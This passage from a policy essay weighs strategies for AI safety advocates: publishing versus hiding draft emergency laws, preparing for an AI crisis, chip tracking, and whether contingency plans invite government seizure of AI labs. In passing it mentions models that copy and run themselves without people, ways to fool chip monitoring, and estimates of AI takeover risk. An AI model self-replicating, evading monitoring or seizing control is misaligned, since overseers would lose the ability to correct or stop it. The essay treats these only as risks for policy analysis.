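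The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. It does not apply to Congress or to a private group's own files, but a draft that the group emails to an agency becomes a record that others can request. One exemption protects an agency's internal deliberations, but it would probably give little protection to an advocacy group's unrequested draft. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover papers that Native American tribes had sent the Interior Department to argue for their own interests.

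The government can protect its own plans much better. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on October 30, 2026, the government told the nonprofit Protect Democracy it was withholding all 30 records it had found about the August framework. They include the seven-page framework, a draft executive order on AI security from May, and 28 messages about which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government cited national security, confidential business information and internal deliberation, among other grounds. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. A court could still order disclosure. Even while the framework is withheld, the public could probably get an outside group's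 suggestions for changing it.

### What exposure costs

The closest example of a leaked takeover plan comes from telecommunications. In January 2018 Axios published a leaked memo that White House officials were discussing. It proposed a single government-built 5G network to protect the country from Chinese surveillance. The wireless industry, politicians in both parties and all five members of the Federal Communications Commission rejected the idea within days, according to Axios' *Federal 5G proposal hits major resistance* (2018).

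Brigadier General Robert Spalding, who wrote the memo, left the National Security Council and returned to the Air Force. TV Tech's *Author of 5G Memo That Never Was Departs White House* reports that it was unclear whether he had leaked the memo, but that some officials blamed him because he had shared it so widely. Hudson Institute's *Debunking the 5G Nationalization Myth* takes his side, blaming threatened wireless companies for the headlines about a government takeover and saying that hopes for national action on 5G languished for two years.

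The leak may not have been the only reason the plan failed, since officials had already raised the general idea with wireless companies in mid-January and received a cool response. But the leak forced the White House to answer for a detailed proposal before the proposal had any allies. One Democratic commissioner thought the memo had correctly identified a problem, but that did little to help. An AI safety group whose private takeover plan leaked would face similar headlines, along with the existing charge that a few donors are secretly steering AI policy.

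Project 2025 survived much worse publicity. By August 2024 more than half of Americans had heard of it, and UMass Amherst described it as an apparent "electoral liability." Trump disowned the project and its director left. After winning the election, Trump again chose Russell Vought, one of the plan's main authors, as budget director, Fortune (2024) reported. In June 2026 Heritage said the administration had implemented 53 percent of the proposals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026). A left-leaning group had counted action on 283 of 532 recommendations by February, also 53 percent. Trump already wanted many of these policies, so the numbers don't show how much the plan influenced him. Still, the case shows that an unpopular plan can succeed if its authors are close to the person who takes power.

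Part of Project 2025 was also kept quiet. In July 2024, Vought told undercover reporters that his team was preparing 350 draft orders, regulations and memos, which he described as "very, very close hold." An aide said they would avoid sending such papers to officials' work email so that journalists could not request them. The Centre for Climate Reporting published both conversations in *Undercover in Project 2025*. ProPublica separately obtained videos of speeches in which Vought said his side was already writing the orders. Secrecy kept the text of the drafts from public criticism, even though the drafting itself became known.

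Spalding's proposal had almost no defenders, while Vought had the backing of a party and then a president. AI safety groups have some support in both parties but no comparable backer, so a leak would probably hurt them more than it hurt Heritage. If the quiet plan in the calculation above has a 30 percent chance of leaking and is worthless if it leaks, the drafters' chance of knowing the text would have to exceed about 63 percent, rather than 44 percent, for the quiet plan to beat the open one.

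### What to publish and what to keep private

The most useful compromise is to publish the draft legal text and keep the tactics private. Public criticism improves a clause about when the government may halt a training run, but not a list of whom to call first. Project 2025 did almost the reverse by publishing its goals and keeping its legal drafts secret. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, the memo that urged AI groups to write runbooks, is closer to this compromise because its author removed a few things before publishing it. Some technical details should also stay private, such as how inspectors would detect a hidden copy of a model, because an attacker could use them and future AI systems might learn them from public text during training.

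Private tactics can leak, so a group should avoid any it would be ashamed to see in a newspaper. A leaked list of committee staff and their phone numbers would be harmless, but a leaked memo about exploiting public panic would discredit the draft law and its authors.

Advocates could also publish the plan as general emergency planning. A guide to AI-related cyberattacks, stolen models and loss of control would interest officials who dislike the idea of nationalization, and it would not suggest that advocates want a takeover. The summary has to be honest, though, and should mention any power in the guide to take over a lab's computers. Someone will eventually find an undisclosed clause, and members of Congress who feel tricked may reject the rest of the guide too. Leaving the power out would make the plan easier to promote, but the plan would then not cover how to limit a takeover.

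Sharing the draft only with staff from both parties is a weaker compromise. It makes each party less likely to treat the plan as the other's project, gives the drafters criticism from people who know what could pass, and preserves some contacts after an election. But a document that dozens of congressional staff have seen is not secret, and Spalding's experience suggests that the author may get the blame for a leak. It would be more useful to have staff from both parties read the draft early and then publish it a few weeks later.

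Some conversations with executive officials will have to stay private, because a government lawyer may want help with a draft order before the department has decided to issue it. Advocates can publish their own template order beforehand and answer the lawyer's questions in confidence. If the government's order later omits the template's expiry date or the company's right to see the evidence, anyone can compare the two texts and ask why.

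## Whether to prepare for a crisis or press for law now

A few people can write a template order or a draft law, but AI safety groups have few people, and drafting for an emergency takes them away from other work. Some critics would rather get a law passed this year. Others would put the effort into tracking AI chips, getting experts into government, or persuading officials that the danger is real. A few think the drafting itself does harm.

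### A crisis that nobody can use

The strategy depends on a crisis that people notice, blame on AI and connect to the right danger. *Against Wake-Up Calls* (Leicht, 2025) gives several reasons why one might never come. As developers add safeguards, casual misuse gets harder, so the small harms that would have alarmed people may not happen. The first to get past the safeguards might be a well-funded group with a stolen model, able to do enormous damage. Until then, the risk would grow without visible harm. Near-misses, such as a supplier refusing an AI agent's suspicious order for a pathogen, rarely make national news.

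People may also learn of AI's role too late. After an attack on a power grid, officials would restore power and tighten security rules for utilities, perhaps long before anyone established that an AI model had written the attack code. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) mentions a cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and nobody had yet confirmed whether AI was involved.

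The crisis might also be about something else. If a fake video of an official set off a stock market panic, Congress would probably regulate fake videos. If AI caused a wave of layoffs, Congress would call in unions and employers. Leicht thinks the first big shock matters most, because politicians will take positions then and be slow to change them.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* sets eight conditions for a useful warning. The event has to be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a policy response must be ready. A pandemic designed with AI would be vivid, but investigators might never trace it to a model, and doctors would be using AI to fight it. The post concludes that perhaps no warning would lead to an adequate response. But it sets a very high standard for adequacy, an immediate halt to the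 development of more capable AI. A crisis that didn't bring about a halt could still lead to a law requiring testing.

Events since 2025 only partly support Leicht. The July attack on Hugging Face has not produced a law, but people noticed it and knew within days that AI was to blame.

*Preparing for a Warning Shot* (2026) argues for planning anyway. Models have very uneven abilities, so one might attempt something it cannot finish and fail in public. Governments could respond well or badly, so preparation could make a difference. Leicht's essay also ends with a call for both better preparation and less reliance on a crisis. It recommends investing in ways to identify AI's role while the public is still paying attention, and forming alliances with the unions and AI ethics groups that a different kind of crisis would bring to prominence.

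### Passing a law before the next shock

By August 2026 Leicht was more worried about crises that officials do act on. *Locked Down* describes a pattern in which officials overreach, critics force a partial retreat, and some of the new control remains. After the June order on Anthropic's models, Leicht expects no sane developer to release a frontier model without asking first. The National Security Agency could hold up a release without forbidding it, by running its tests slowly and returning the company's call on Monday instead of Friday. Many people, including safety advocates, would welcome each step because it would respond to a real danger. Intelligence agencies could end up making the main decisions about AI where outsiders can't check them.

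Leicht therefore wants Congress to pass a minimal law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, even if waiting might produce a better one. The essay also proposes outside evaluators good enough to compete with the government's own, and an agency that could investigate AI incidents and issue subpoenas but not write rules.

Leicht's advice in 2024 was quite different. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that safety advocates had pushed for binding rules too early, when the rules had immediate costs but the harms they addressed were still hypothetical. California's governor vetoed the best-known bill, SB 1047, and the fight over it left an organized opposition. Some advocates had also made AI-designed pathogens sound more imminent than later evidence supported, which damaged their credibility. The two positions are compatible, since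 by mid-2026 the risks were much more concrete and the executive branch was already acting. But if the right time to push for binding rules can change that much in two years, it is useful to have a current draft.

The bill's drawback is that it would override state laws. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), any later strengthening would have to come from Congress, which has so far passed nothing in this area. Leicht thinks the bill is worth this drawback because it would start building federal capacity. The risk is that Congress would consider the matter settled and lose interest in stronger provisions.

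Contingency planners can reply that pressing for law now has not worked either, since senators blocked both Kennedy's and Warner's bills in September. They can also argue that the Patriot Act, which Leicht uses as a warning about laws passed in a hurry, shows the need to prepare, because in 2001 the Justice Department had a full text and its critics did not.

Advocates face this choice now. In January 2026, Leicht predicted a brief policy window just after the midterm elections, followed by political chaos once the presidential primaries began. If that is right, the window is already open.

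### Losing the means of control

A government might also wait so long that it could no longer restrain AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how this could happen. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model, so it is much easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than from using one.

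Barnett identifies 15 developments that could remove the option. They concern chip tracking, limits on training, the existence of dangerous models, and politics. The table groups them by how hard they would be to undo.

| Barnett's judgment | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can operate and copy itself without people |
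| Difficult to reverse | Untracked chips; untracked chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

More efficient algorithms are a particular problem for a draft law held in reserve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, matching a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, and the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not cover the new model.

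Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett wants governments to act early, and recommends five steps that should cost relatively little:

- Find existing stockpiles of AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.
- Keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places by controlling exports of manufacturing equipment.
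- Develop monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use.
- Require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware, and protect employees who report dangers.
- Begin sharing information with China, such as the locations of major data centers.

Some of these steps would burden certain people heavily. A university that wanted its own chips, for example, might object to having to rent them, and a chip that stops working when it can't confirm its location would be a nuisance to its owner. Barnett also has a demanding goal, a worldwide limit on training that rival states can verify. A US government takeover of a few labs would need much less, because officials already know where the labs are and most AI chips are in American data centers.

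Even so, a late takeover could leave the government with much less to offer in an international agreement. If the lab had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, the government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove to China that it had.

This is a good argument against waiting, but contingency planners could still draft an emergency law while supporting all five steps. However good their draft is, they can't create a reliable record of the country's chips in the week after a disaster.

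### Building capacity without heavy rules

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a different kind of preparation. Governments would avoid strict regulation for now, and spend heavily on the people, information and legal authority they would need to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, make four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI might transform society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
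2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to govern it.
3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such important military uses.
4. Building the capacity to do so takes years.

An online preview by Winter and Bullock included a fifth assumption, absent from the final list, that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. This assumption helps explain their reluctance to restrict AI now. Someone who expected the risks to be greater could accept the other four and still want a halt.

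Their main policies would give the government more information and more experts. Developers would report on their most capable models, and auditors would check whether the companies followed their own safety plans. Federal law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers, even when no one had broken a law. Congress would make the government's AI testing center permanent by law and fund it properly. Agencies would hire more specialists, perhaps keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies, and set security standards to protect models from theft. Congress would not override state laws until it had decided what should replace them.

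They also want definitions that an agency can update. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had reportedly cost less than $6 million.

Emergency orders drafted in advance would give officials something to sign, but Winter and Bullock want the government to have people who can judge whether to sign it. They are willing to spend almost without limit, and argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless could still be worth its cost. The same reasoning would easily justify paying for emergency drafts.

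But Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any major expansion of emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government threatened to use the kind of power people might want it to have in a real emergency. Contingency planners could fill this gap. The Progressive makes a similar point about California, where companies must report an AI catastrophe within fifteen days but no government body has the power to respond. A draft law that requires a court hearing and has an expiry date could be safer than again using an old law beyond its intended purpose, though a president might still abuse it.

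Building capacity may also be less politically realistic than it looks. A reader of Bullock's shorter version (2026) pointed out that on June 29 the Supreme Court had ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president. An agency can't easily build neutral expertise if each president can replace its leaders.

### Persuasion first

Some advocates think the field already has enough proposals, and that too few officials believe in the danger. One of them, a think tank director, counted 40 members of Congress, about 7 percent, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. The number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months.

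The case for persuasion also relies on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if companies and governments try about as hard as they do now, and at about 7 percent under a strong, enforced international agreement, a figure he later raised to about 19 percent. These guesses by one researcher suggest that political will could be extremely valuable, but they don't show how much of it another hundred meetings would produce.

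Persuasion is slow. In one study, ten minutes of careful discussion on the doorstep shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Although the study covered voters rather than officials, it supports the view that one meeting is rarely enough. According to a 2025 estimate, US AI governance had the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The think tank director would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher.

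In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* (2025), the activist Holly Elmore rejects the hope that smaller disasters will persuade people. She argues that an event changes people's minds only if they already believe such an event would show that AI is dangerous, recognize it quickly when it happens, and see an obvious next step. A draft law helps only with the last of these.

Contingency planners can reply that senators in September 2026 already believed in the danger but were divided over who should have authority and what should happen to state laws. More meetings about the danger would not settle those disagreements, though a well-negotiated draft might. The think tank director also recommends having analysis and relationships ready before a crisis, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to divide effort between preparing for a crisis and pressing for law now.

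### Whether a plan invites a takeover

The most serious charge against contingency planning is that it could help cause the event it prepares for. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some officials would like control of a lab but hold back because they don't know how to take it or what would happen next.
2. A ready plan shows them which law to use and how to keep the lab running.
3. It also makes a takeover look respectable, because people known for caution wrote it.
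4. Some takeovers therefore happen that otherwise would not have.
5. Those takeovers do more harm than the plan's safety provisions prevent.

This holds only if some officials are holding back because they lack a plan, and the advocates' plan would give them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. A takeover must also be worse, on balance, than leaving the lab in private hands.

Even a small increase in the chance of a takeover could outweigh the benefit of a contingency plan. As an invented example, suppose a takeover is harmful and has a 20 percent chance of happening without the plan. If the plan's safety provisions survived in a quarter of takeovers and halved the harm when they did, they would reduce the average harm of a takeover by one-eighth. The plan would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a takeover above about 23 percent. If the provisions survived half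 the time, the limit would be about 27 percent.

Winter and Bullock discuss a similar objection, that officials who have a power will start to see reasons to use it. They reply that it would be shortsighted to keep regulators weak, and that elected officials should supervise them. But they left emergency powers out of their own list, so they seem to accept part of the objection.

The usual answer is that officials already have powers and plans of their own. Leicht suggests that anyone with a good language model, the export rules and the Defense Production Act could work out in an afternoon how to turn a lab into a nearly governmental body. Leicht is sure that somebody in the Biden White House did this, but that is a guess. There is better evidence that the idea is already familiar. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes any government ownership of AI, senior officials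 have reportedly held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Senator Sanders wants a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. The administration had also taken stakes or special shares in a dozen companies over the previous year, and had used its rights over U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open.

This answer is convincing about the idea of a takeover and the legal route to one, but less so about practical details, since the mistakes in the June order suggest that officials knew little about how a lab works. A guide to keeping researchers at work and computers running would have given them new information, and it would be just as useful to a president who wanted a weapon or, as in Chile, to a government its authors could not choose. Limits on an order, such as a court hearing, an expiry date and a duty to publish test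 results, carry less of this risk because they don't make a lab easier to seize.

Talking about a takeover can also help bring one about, even if no one has drafted a plan for it. In *Threading the Needle* (2025), Leicht called the shift of AI into national security a self-fulfilling prophecy and denied that it was inevitable. By August 2026, Leicht thought the shift was going to happen but still saw little use in describing its most aggressive versions. Contingency planners could likewise draft plans for a takeover without telling officials that one is certain.

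### Questions of fact and questions of budget

Evidence could narrow several of these disagreements. Researchers could test Leicht's doubts about usable crises by measuring how often investigators identify AI's role in an attack within a month. Barnett's warning depends partly on how many chips are outside large data centers. Advocates could also ask members of Congress who already accept the danger which bill they would vote for. If most named the same bill, the main task would be persuading their colleagues, but negotiation would matter more if their support was split among several bills.

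It is hard to find out whether a published plan makes a government takeover more likely, because takeovers are rare and officials seldom explain where they got an idea. People may also disagree about whether a dangerous model is worse under a company's control or a president's. Their answers depend partly on facts about the company and the president, and partly on how much they fear concentrated power compared with an accident.

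Most of the remaining disagreement is about staff and money. None of the first four alternatives requires a group to discard its emergency draft, and some of the work overlaps. A meeting about a current bill also gives the group a contact for a crisis, and if the bill fails, the group can save the text for later use. A lawyer may need a few weeks to write a first draft of a shutdown clause, and a tenth version would add much less than the first. Updating the thresholds and contact lists would take some time every year.

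Advocates can divide their working hours between preparing for a crisis and pressing for law now more easily than they can divide their influence. An advocate who persuades a senator to vote for a minimal law in December may find it hard to go back in February and ask for a stronger one.
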